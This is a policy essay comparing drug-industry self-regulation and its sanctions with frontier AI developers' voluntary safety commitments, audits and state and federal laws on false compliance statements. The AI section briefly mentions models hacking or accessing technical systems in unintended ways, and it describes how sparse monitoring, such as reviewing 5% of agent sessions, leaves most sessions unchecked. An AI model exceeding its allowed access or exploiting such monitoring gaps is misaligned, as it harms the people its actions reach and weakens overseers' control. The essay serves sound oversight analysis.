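Federal cases against drug companies have continued since, although not all end with admissions. In May 2026 Takeda agreed to pay $13.6 million over alleged improper payments, but the Department of Justice (2026) noted that the claims were only allegations and that there had been no determination of liability. Settlements are a poor guide to how common misconduct is. Prosecutors choose cases with good evidence and large sums, often because an employee came forward, so a company with no settlements may have behaved well or may never have had a whistleblower.

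### Britain's published rulings

Breaches are much better documented in Britain because the industry there runs a complaints system similar to a court. PhRMA's British counterpart, the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), set up the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA) in 1993 to administer its code. Doctors, competitors, employees and members of the public can complain. A panel rules on each allegation and publishes a report that names the company. Either side can appeal to a board that includes doctors, a pharmacist and a patient advocate as well as people from industry.

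A company that accepts a ruling against it pays a charge and promises to stop (an "undertaking"). Sanctions for serious cases include audits, public reprimands, corrective statements and suspension from the ABPI. In *Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion*, Zetterqvist, Merlo and Mulinari (2015) compared this system with the similar one run by the Swedish industry.

| 2004–2012 | United Kingdom | Sweden |
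|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 933 | 916 |
| Cases in breach | 597 | 536 |
| Cases judged serious | 100 | 101 |
| Complaints from the body's own monitoring | 2 | 430 |
| Average charges per year, 2009–2012 | €765,000 | €447,000 |
| Charges as a share of drug sales | 0.0051% | 0.014% |

In each country, companies broke the code more than once a week on average, counting only detected cases. The British panel also found 38 breaches of undertakings that companies had given after earlier rulings. The charges are too small to deter companies, since British companies paid about €51 for every million euros of sales. At that rate, the whole British industry would need more than 600 years to pay what Novartis paid in its one American settlement.

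Sweden and Britain find different kinds of breach because they look in different ways. Swedish companies must send their advertisements and mailings to an examiner, who reads them and opens cases. This catches misleading claims but would not reveal a paid dinner, and none of Sweden's 101 serious cases concerned gifts, hospitality or sponsorship. The British authority does very little monitoring and relies on complaints, including 45 from current or former industry employees. It found serious breaches of its rules on hospitality and on gifts, though more than half of all its findings concerned information and claims about drugs, which the FDA would handle in the United States.

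Breaches can fall simply because companies advertise less. In Sweden, rulings against companies fell by 23% between 2004 and 2012, but there is little sign that their advertising became more honest. The number of promotional items they submitted fell by 41%, so breaches per item submitted rose by about 30%.

A longer British study, *Patterns of company misconduct, recidivism, and complaint resolution delays*, by Mulinari, Pashley and Ozieranski, examined 1,776 complaints from 2004 to 2021 and found that the problem had persisted. The University of Bath, where Ozieranski works, reports that the authority found breaches in more than 1,100 cases, involving 159 companies. About a fifth of those cases included a ruling under Clause 2, which the authority reserves for conduct that discredits the industry. Twenty companies broke the code in at least half of the 18 years.

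Clause 2 rulings averaged about 11 a year until 2018, then rose to 25 in 2019, 30 in 2020 and 23 in 2021. Companies may have behaved worse, or the panel may have become stricter. Not every such ruling involves a danger to patients. Undark describes one against Pfizer, whose British employees had liked and shared an American colleague's post about trial results for its then-unlicensed Covid-19 vaccine.

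The authority also became slower. It took about three months on average to complete a case in 2004, but almost nine for complaints lodged in 2021. Most advertising campaigns will have had their effect by then. The ABPI has since raised fees related to complaints, according to Medical Xpress' *Huge delays in dealing with complaints against UK drug companies revealed* (2024). Nine months is still much shorter than the nine years the Novartis case took in the American courts.

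### Do published breaches show that the system works?

The industry responds to these numbers by arguing that published breaches show the system is working, and some evidence supports this. A country with no rulings may have well-behaved companies, or it may have nobody checking. *Complaints about Violations of Voluntary and Pharmaceutical Industry-Run Medicine Promotion Codes* counted only 47 complaints in Canada in ten years, under two codes, while Britain received almost 100 a year. None of the six complaints under the Canadian industry association's own code succeeded. Many of the same companies operate in both countries, so better conduct in Canada is unlikely to explain a twentyfold difference in complaints.

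Fierce Pharma's *‘Persistent and severe misconduct’ triggers call for reform* reports that Mulinari and colleagues, who criticize the British system, wrote that Britain appears better at identifying possible breaches than most other countries. They suspect that much misconduct elsewhere in Europe goes undetected. But they also argue that widespread repeat offending shows that the British system fails to deter misconduct.

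Both claims can be true, because a system can be fairly good at finding breaches and bad at preventing them. Britain's system seems to be roughly like this. The reply works as a defense of publishing rulings but is much weaker as a defense of the sanctions, because if the sanctions worked, one would expect fewer companies to breach the code repeatedly.

In March 2023 the ABPI used the strongest of those sanctions against the Danish company Novo Nordisk, suspending it for two years over "serious breaches" of the code. The company had sponsored courses for health professionals about its weight-loss drug Saxenda without making clear how far it was involved, and the training played down the drug's side effects. The University of Bath calls this the harshest penalty ever imposed on a drug company, although Zetterqvist and colleagues had already found three rulings between 2004 and 2012 that led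 to temporary suspension.

Novo Nordisk said it was disappointed but accepted the decision, and its chief executive apologized for the lack of disclosure. The authority later publicly rebuked the company again for failing to disclose millions in payments to health care groups. The company blamed an accounting error.

A suspended company is embarrassed and loses its say in the trade association, but it can still sell drugs. Novo Nordisk launched its much more successful weight-loss drug, Wegovy, in Britain in September 2023, six months into its suspension. The ABPI took the company back in 2025. In *Self-regulation of UK's pharmaceutical industry*, Ozieranski, Mulinari and colleagues (2025) attribute that decision to systemic failures.

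### Chemical plants that promised to be careful

It is hard to test whether companies follow drug codes because nobody measures good behavior directly. Pollution codes are easier to test because American factories must report their toxic emissions every year, whether or not they have signed a code. The chemical industry's American trade association started the Responsible Care program in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, safety and dealings with local communities, but for many years the program did not require outside checks.

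*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, were not cleaning up faster than other chemical companies and were, if anything, improving more slowly. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tried to account for companies choosing whether to join, and estimated that taking part raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the program. One explanation is that the program's good name protected its weaker members from criticism, so they had less reason to spend money on cleaner plants.

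The same two researchers reached a much more favorable result on accidents, estimating in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) that Responsible Care made them about 69% less likely. The results may differ because emissions mostly harm the neighbors, while an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, which gives managers a reason to follow good advice on preventing one.

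If that is right, a drug company should readily follow the ban on mugs, which saves it money, but be slower to stop hiring its heaviest prescribers as speakers. The Novartis and Gilead cases fit this prediction, though two cases are too few to confirm it.

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied when companies keep such promises. They examined American industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had committed to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators were watching them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor compliance record. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

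This is partly encouraging for the PhRMA Code, because federal prosecutors and whistleblowers do watch drug companies, but less so for the companies that cause the most concern. Bentivoglio and colleagues note that Novartis and the OIG had entered into three compliance agreements since 2010, and Short and Toffel would expect a company with that history to break its commitments.

### How much credit does the Code deserve?

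American doctors reported fewer gifts and payments in a 2009 survey than in one five years earlier, and the Code may have helped. The 2002 version, which already banned most entertainment, was in force until a few months before the second survey. But federal fraud cases, hospital rules and some doctors' decisions to stop seeing representatives also tended to reduce gifts and payments. Free samples fell too, although the Code still allowed them, which suggests that these other pressures caused a good share of the decline.

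The Code probably made the most difference in curbing gifts such as branded pens and mugs, which no federal law specifically banned. It probably had the least to do with any improvement in speaker programs, because its detailed rules on them came in 2022, after the Novartis settlement and the OIG's fraud alert.

There is stronger evidence that prosecutions changed conduct, at least within the companies prosecuted. A legally binding agreement required Novartis to drop restaurant dinners, and auditors can check whether it has. But prosecution is slow. The Gilead settlement came more than seven years after the last of the conduct it covers, and many of the managers responsible may have moved on by then.

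The effect of disclosure is harder to assess. Companies have published their payments since 2013, and total spending hasn't clearly fallen, so publicity alone doesn't seem to have deterred many of them from paying doctors. It may have discouraged the payments that look worst, such as tickets to a ball game, but yearly totals can't show whether it did.

The payment data can't be used to test the 2009 revision because they begin after it. They do cover the years before and after the 2022 revision took effect that January, so a researcher could compare what signatories and other companies spent on speaker programs in each period. The pandemic would complicate the comparison, as would the OIG's alert, which applied to both groups.

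## What have frontier AI developers promised, and who checks?

Frontier AI developers made their main voluntary promise to the US government on September 29, 2026, when six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Each company promised to run safety controls on its models, to have an internal team and an outside auditor check those controls, and to put a board committee in charge of the results. The promise of an outside audit goes further than the PhRMA Code, which only encourages one. But the document doesn't require the executives who signed it to sign again or to tell the public what the auditor found.

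### Four layers of control

Each company must have "four layers of controls and audits", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which quotes much of the document. The most basic layer is internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it is aligned, meaning roughly that it behaves as its developer intends. The company must monitor models during training and deployment, with attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It must also ensure that its models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways, a clause that followed several such incidents in 2026.

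An internal team then checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator separately assesses the controls. An independent board committee oversees everyone involved. It receives reports from the people who run the controls, the internal team and the external assessor, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

Public companies already handle their accounts in much this way, with internal controls, internal and outside auditors, and an audit committee of independent directors. PhRMA borrowed executive certification from Sarbanes-Oxley but made the outside check optional. The AI companies have promised an audit but have not promised executive certification.

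The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what each control is intended to do. Suppose a developer's policy is to review a random 5% of the sessions in which its AI agents work on outside websites. If it does review 5%, the auditor can report that the control operates as intended. Any given dangerous session would still have a 95% chance of going unreviewed, but the auditor has no basis in the document for calling 5% too low. The PhRMA Code's cap on speaking fees has the same weakness, since each drug company sets its own cap.

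The companies agreed to meet regularly to work out safety standards and best practices. If they settle on a common minimum, an auditor could measure each company against it as well as against the company's own plans.

### Who signed, and what "morally binding" means

Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI and Greg Brockman of OpenAI signed the accord. Brockman is OpenAI's president, not its chief executive. President Trump also signed the document and published it on Truth Social.

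None of the six companies had a compliance officer or head of safety sign. At a drug company, the compliance officer signs the PhRMA certificate, and that officer's job is to know whether the procedures exist. A chief executive who signs alone may be relying on a short briefing.

Trump published the document as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in the Center for AI Safety newsletter *AISN #83*, explain that "super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI in general, so the accord isn't limited to future systems more intelligent than any human.

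Trump called the agreement "morally binding". He also compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The White House announced no way of enforcing it, as Duball pointed out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and Mascellino reported that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The accord itself sets no penalty, but a company that ignores it may face embarrassment and an angry president, which could hurt its chances of winning government contracts.

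### Five deadlines

The September document had no dates. On December 3, 2026, the six companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates, and the White House published them that evening. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives the full list, which names SpaceX where the September document had xAI.

| Deadline | What each company committed to | What remains open |
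|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | How large the team is and whether it can stop a release |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | What the auditor may see and when the work must end |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How soon the controls must follow |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | How strict the standards are |
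| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | What happens if the committee doesn't meet |

Some of these commitments are easy to check. By early January it should be clear whether each company has announced a roadmap, and a company that has hired an auditor has a strong incentive to name it. Forming an internal team may require little of developers that already have large safety departments. Setting minimum standards is the hardest commitment to judge from outside, because a company could adopt a weak standard on January 30 and meet the deadline.

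The order is also slightly odd, because companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have the standards that the auditors will presumably use. This could work well if the auditors help write demanding standards, but they would then be less independent when judging those standards. The companies have also set no date for the auditors to finish, so a developer could hire one in December, argue about access until the summer, and still keep its promise.

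The companies also choose their own auditors, and the December deadlines don't require anyone to approve the choice. The FTC, by contrast, must approve Meta's privacy assessor.

Faisal (2026) observed in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that missing a deadline carries no penalty. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor, which called the whole arrangement a "nonbinding accord".

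### The task force that watches

The administration's Super Intelligence Force, which agreed these dates with the companies, is the closest thing to an enforcer. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. He previously ran the SEC, so he has relevant experience with executive certifications.

The task force started work in October on a 120-day timetable and told AI companies to report incidents. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But it has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it can't enforce that warning itself. It can call meetings and ask questions, and its members can take concerns back to agencies that do have legal powers.

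The industry might eventually do the checking itself. Clayton may let the companies set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Such organizations vary widely. American securities brokers must belong to one that writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them, under the SEC's supervision. PhRMA also writes rules for its industry, but it doesn't inspect anyone. An AI organization with the securities body's powers would be a real change, while one like PhRMA would mostly be a forum for the companies.

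### Promises before and alongside

In July 2023, seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House on safety, security and trust. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023), they promised to test their systems internally and externally, partly through independent experts, to share information about risks, and to invest in protection against hackers and disloyal insiders.

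Eight more companies joined that September (White House, 2023), and Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024 (White House, 2024). O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that the commitments didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The Joint Commitment partly addresses this by making each company responsible for hiring an auditor, but it has fewer signatories, and Amazon and Microsoft are not among them.

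At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework defining the level of risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. This is a much stronger promise than anything in the Joint Commitment, which requires controls and audits but doesn't commit a company to stop. But each company defines "intolerable" for itself, so one that sets the level high enough may never have to stop.

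A separate American scheme covers vetting new models before release. In August 2026 the White House reviewed a draft with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and others. Fortune (2026) reported that participation is voluntary and that only the companies that may choose to participate would know the details. The public can't hold companies to promises it isn't allowed to read, though secrecy may be sensible for some tests, since a published list of dangerous questions would help people misuse a model.

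The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9, 2026, signed by six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Google and Meta did not sign. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Like "modest" in the PhRMA rule on meals, "where appropriate" leaves the judgment to the company.

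In December 2026 several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, agreed to the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for "responsible development" that grew out of a meeting King Charles III held in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that organizes conferences on British-American relations, drafted the text (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). The companies commit to a "human-centred approach" to AI. A developer is unlikely to admit that its approach isn't human-centred, and an auditor would probably struggle to prove it.

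Anthropic and OpenAI have signed all the published texts above. Microsoft signed the Paris Call but not the Joint Commitment, and Google signed the Joint Commitment but not the Paris Call. To find out what a developer has promised, a customer therefore has to check several documents, each with its own list of companies, whereas PhRMA keeps one list for one code. But having several texts probably leads more companies to promise something, because an AI company that objects to one can still sign another, while a drug company has to sign the whole PhRMA Code or stay off the list.

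### Did companies keep their earlier promises?

Outsiders have tried to score AI companies on how well they keep their promises, but nobody seems to have done the same for signatories of the PhRMA Code. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a detailed scoring guide based on the eight commitments of 2023 to score the public disclosures of the sixteen companies that made them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was about 50%.

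The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

The scores measure disclosure, so a company that scored zero may still have excellent security for its weights and not want to describe it to potential thieves. The public can't distinguish that company from one that did nothing, but a certificate could help. An executive could certify that security procedures exist, and an outside verifier could confirm it, without publishing how they work.

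The AI Safety Index, from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, is broader in scope. A panel of outside experts grades companies' safety practices using public information and the companies' survey answers. In the December 2025 edition, which covered eight companies, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top grade of C+. Google DeepMind received a C, and the other five, including Meta and xAI, received a D or slightly lower.

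These grades reflect what the panel thinks companies should do, so a company that kept every promise could still get a D if it had promised little. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, so readers who disagree with its views may discount the grades, even though the panel assigns them. The study of the 2023 commitments is a better guide to whether companies keep their promises, while the index is a better guide to whether they promised enough.

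Both were published before the Joint Commitment and without access to companies' internal records. An auditor with that access could settle questions they couldn't, such as whether model weights are secure, but only if the company lets the auditor publish the answer.

### The Joint Commitment beside the PhRMA Code

None of the voluntary AI texts described here appears to require a chief executive to certify anything annually. The Joint Commitment resembles PhRMA's certificate in that executives signed it by hand, but it sets no date for them to sign again.

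| | PhRMA Code | Joint Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Chief executive and chief compliance officer | One senior executive per company, and President Trump |
| How often | Every year | Once |
| What the signature vouches for | The company has procedures to foster compliance | The company will have controls, audits and board oversight |
| Public list | On PhRMA's website, with the status of each certificate | Published signatures, with no yearly update |
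| Complaints | PhRMA refers them to the company's compliance officer | No stated route |
| Outside check | Encouraged every three years, to confirm that procedures exist | Promised, to assess whether controls work, with no stated interval |
| Sanction | None named | None named |

The signed statements differ most in what could make them false. PhRMA's certificate describes the company's current state, so it can be false on the day an executive signs it. The AI executives promised what their companies would do, so their statement can't be shown to be false until a company fails to do it, and the companies had no deadline before December.

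A promise made only once also loses force over time. If one of the six companies replaces its chief executive in 2028, the new one will not have signed the accord and may regard it as a predecessor's publicity exercise. The company could quietly stop its audits that year and its name would still be on the 2026 document. A new drug company chief executive, by contrast, has to sign PhRMA's certificate within about a year, or the company's entry lapses. Few outsiders may notice the lapse, but the compliance officer will, and will probably raise it.

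The Joint Commitment's outside check is clearly better. An AI company's auditor is supposed to find out whether the controls work, not only whether the company has written them down. That is harder, and AI auditors mostly lack the professional standards and long history of earlier cases that financial auditors can rely on. Still, an auditor who tries to find out whether the controls work and partly fails is more useful than one who correctly reports that they are written down.

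Neither system works well for a person who sees something wrong and wants to report it. PhRMA at least tells complainants where their complaints will go. Under the Joint Commitment, an engineer who thinks the controls have failed could go to the internal team, the auditor or the board committee, but none of them has a stated duty to respond. The task force has told companies to report incidents, but this relies on companies choosing to report themselves.

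### A first step, or a pledge without an enforcer?

Supporters see the accord as a flexible start. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it "in many ways a positive step" toward a standard for self-regulation, though it leaves other questions open. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Because the companies plan to keep meeting, they could also update their standards much faster than Congress could amend a law.

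Trump defended letting the companies police themselves by telling reporters that the models are so complex that "it's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into" them. The drug industry similarly argues that it knows its medicines best. But the accord Trump had just signed calls for an outside auditor, so the companies must think an auditor can understand enough of a model to be useful.

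Two of the signatories, Amodei and Zuckerberg, were more modest and called the accord only "a start". Its text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Such a law or regulation doesn't look imminent, because Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse.

Critics reply that competing companies won't slow down just because they promised to. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that the only way to reduce the harm is through "robust legal liability, regulation", and changing the competition that pushes developers toward unsafe decisions. Pascal argued that the American people suffer the consequences of those decisions.

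The chemical industry's record under Responsible Care supports part of this criticism. If companies mainly keep the promises that protect themselves, AI developers will probably be willing to work on controls that stop their models from hacking other companies, since such hacks lead to lawsuits and bad headlines. They have less reason to delay a profitable model by three months because an auditor wants more tests, particularly if a competitor won't wait.

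The December deadlines came a little over nine weeks after the signing, without any new law, so the companies do respond to some kinds of pressure, and "the only way" is probably too strong. An audit could also have an effect that its sponsors didn't plan, because directors can no longer say they didn't know a control doesn't work once an auditor has told a board committee so in writing.

But the critics are right that nobody has the job of acting on a broken promise. The PhRMA Code was also purely voluntary at first, but drug companies already had to worry about federal prosecutors. AI companies need a comparable reason not to ignore the Joint Commitment.

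## What law would stand behind an AI executive's signature?

If an AI executive falsely certified that a company had followed its safety framework, the company would risk a penalty of up to $1 million per violation under current California law. No state appears to require such a certificate. Other laws carry larger penalties, but they mostly protect customers or investors, or haven't passed yet.

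A certificate can also be true but nearly meaningless. A PhRMA certificate, for example, can be true even if 40 of the company's lunches broke the Code. Most of the laws below can punish a false certificate, but few address this problem.

### California's ban on false statements

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies most of its rules to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The law also bans any "materially false or misleading statement" about that compliance.

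The ban would cover a voluntary yearly certificate, just as it would cover a blog post. Suppose a framework promises to test every new model for its ability to help build biological weapons, and the company skips the test for one model. If the chief executive then certifies that the company followed its framework, the company may have committed two violations, the skipped test and the false certification.

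The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who signed without asking anyone might have believed the certificate but would struggle to show that the belief was reasonable, so the law gives signers some reason to check.

The law gives developers much less reason to promise anything difficult. If the executive certifies only that the company has procedures to foster compliance, a skipped test doesn't make the certificate false. *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, points out that the law sets no particular standards for the framework. A developer can therefore write a vague one, which is harder to break than a specific one. It can also weaken an inconvenient framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

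The penalty is small for companies of this size. At the $500 million threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, the equivalent of $100 for someone who earns $50,000. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, it is the equivalent of $5. The company pays, not the executive, and only the state attorney general can sue.

An earlier version of the bill was much tougher. According to the committee, it set the maximum penalty at $10 million and the revenue threshold at $100 million, so a company at the threshold could have lost 10% of a year's revenue for one violation. The legislature also removed a provision that would have required independent audits starting in 2030.

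A lawsuit would hurt a developer more than the penalty alone, since it could bring internal emails into court and worry customers. But someone has to discover the false statement first. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as letting companies design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims, and argues that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

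### New York's regulator and Illinois's auditors

New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), copies California's ban on false statements and its exception for good faith. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The maximum for a first violation is now $1 million instead of $10 million, and for later ones it is $3 million instead of $30 million.

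Another difference is who administers the law. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will monitor compliance and that the department can write rules "as needed". The department already requires banks and insurers to file either a yearly certificate of cybersecurity compliance or an account of their failures. It might try to require a similar filing from AI developers without new legislation. A developer could object that the department may only carry out the duties in the Act, not add new ones, and a court might agree.

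The department will also publish a list of large developers that have filed a disclosure statement, which they must renew every two years. The statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, so the list will show which companies have registered but not whether they have kept their promises.

Illinois went further on checking compliance. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. From January 1, 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law and explains each deviation. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

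An audit like this would make a false certificate much riskier. A chief executive who certified full compliance in March would look dishonest or careless if the auditor listed four deviations in June. Most would probably wait for the audit before signing, which would be an improvement. The Illinois law's penalties are the same as New York's. DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law also bans false statements about compliance, again with an exception for good faith.

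These state laws may not last. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and DWT named California's and New York's as possible prime targets.

### The certificate California almost required

California came close to requiring a far stronger certificate than PhRMA's. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the bill's March version would have required developers to certify their compliance to a new state agency every year, with the signature of the chief technology officer or a more senior executive, unless they could reasonably rule out dangerous capabilities in the model. The committee mentioned perjury only for a separate document, in which a developer declared before training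 that a model would be safe enough to be exempt from most of the rules.

By its June 5 draft, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) also required the yearly certificate to be made under penalty of perjury. The certificate had to describe the model's hazardous capabilities, report test results, and assess the risk that the company's safety protocol might be inadequate. PhRMA has never asked drug executives for a written assessment of how their companies' precautions could fail.

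Opponents concentrated on the perjury clause. Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, promoted the idea that software developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explains that this was mistaken because a person commits perjury in California only by willfully stating something they know to be false. Wiener answered, "Good faith mistakes are not perjury." Brookings also reports a better objection, that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the clause.

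Wiener removed it in August. Calvin explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that certificates became "statements of compliance" and would go to the attorney general, because the amendments also dropped the planned agency. Calvin worked for one of the bill's sponsors and presented the changes as answers to the concerns of industry, academics and open-source developers.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) removed the threat of perjury from the statement but added a useful requirement that the signing officer describe how they had verified compliance. The description had to include the materials they had reviewed, the testing that supported the statement and how to contact any outsiders they had relied on. A chief technology officer who had read only a two-page briefing would have had to disclose that. An independent auditor would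 also have checked the company's compliance every year from 2026.

Dropping perjury probably made less difference than one would expect from the argument over it. Brookings points out that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and that intent is hard to prove, as Richard Scrushy's acquittal over HealthSouth's accounts also shows. Civil liability for lying to the government remained. Even without a trial, a criminal threat can lead an executive's lawyer to insist on evidence before anyone signs, but the new description of how the officer had checked would have had some of the same effect.

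Another August amendment weakened the bill further by letting the attorney general seek the main penalty only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Brookings says Anthropic requested the change. A false statement that had not yet caused harm or such a threat would not have incurred that penalty. For a first violation, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. That maximum would have been at least $10 million for a newly trained model above the bill's $100 million cost threshold.

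Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he mainly objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and he did not single out the certificate. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which requires neither a certificate nor an audit. SB 53 is the weaker law, but it is easier to use in one respect, because the attorney general can sue over a false statement before anyone gets hurt.

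### A federal bill that asks auditors to sign

Representative Jay Obernolte's pending federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they had substantially complied with their own frameworks. The auditor could have no financial interest in the developer, and the fee could not depend on the result. The lead auditor would sign to certify the results, but the audit provisions don't require the developer's executives to sign anything.

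The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years, would also need a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would report to the department at least every six months, and its lead assessor would certify that the report was accurate and omitted nothing material.

These verifiers would judge whether a company's safeguards were good enough, not only whether the company had followed them. Unlike an auditor under the Joint Commitment, a licensed verifier could object that a developer reviewed only 5% of its AI agents' sessions. It would also have a reason to object, because it could lose its license if it failed to flag inadequate safeguards in models it had verified.

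The bill's penalties are much heavier than the states'. They can reach $1 million for each day of a violation, so a developer that ignored its framework for a year could owe $365 million.

But the bill restricts false statements less than California's law does. It bans only knowing falsehoods in the transparency report that a developer publishes with a new model, so it normally wouldn't cover a chief executive's annual certificate. The bill would also prevent states from imposing their own duties on frontier developers in this area, and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. Congress could therefore make it far more expensive to break a safety framework while removing the clearest penalty for lying about it. An amendment extending the ban to knowing falsehoods in any statement about compliance would fix this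 fairly easily.

### What customers and investors can rely on

Federal law already bans deceptive business claims, whether or not anybody signs them. The FTC enforces this ban and has applied it to claims about voluntary codes. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million to settle FTC charges over tracking users of Apple's Safari browser, including a charge that it had misrepresented its compliance with an advertising industry code.

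The FTC could seek that penalty because Google was already under an order from an earlier case. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. An AI developer might therefore pay no fine for a first false certificate, though an order like Facebook's, with 20 years of outside assessments, is a serious burden.

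*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the FTC subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations. The FTC reportedly sought documents on their safeguards as well as on incidents. An investigator would need such documents to test a safety certificate, though a subpoena doesn't show that either company deceived anyone.

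Investors have stronger rights than customers. When a company first offers its shares to the public, its chief executive and chief financial officer sign a registration statement, which includes the prospectus. If it contains a materially false claim, investors can sue the company under the Securities Act of 1933 without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. The executives who signed are personally liable too, unless they show they investigated reasonably. A specific claim about safety testing in Anthropic's prospectus would therefore have stronger legal backing than any PhRMA certificate.

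Once a company's shares trade publicly, its executives must also sign Sarbanes-Oxley certificates, as the heads of Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, already do. If an annual report stated that the company had followed its safety framework all year, the chief executive's ordinary certificate would cover that statement as well as the accounts.

Courts often treat general claims about compliance as too vague to mislead an investor. The health insurer Cigna told investors that it had established policies and procedures to comply with the applicable requirements. Shareholders sued after regulators found serious failures, and in 2019 a federal appeals court threw out the case, partly because it found that no reasonable investor would rely on such a generic statement. Cigna's statement closely resembled PhRMA's certificate, so a lawyer advising an AI company would see that a vague certificate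 is safer to sign than a precise one.

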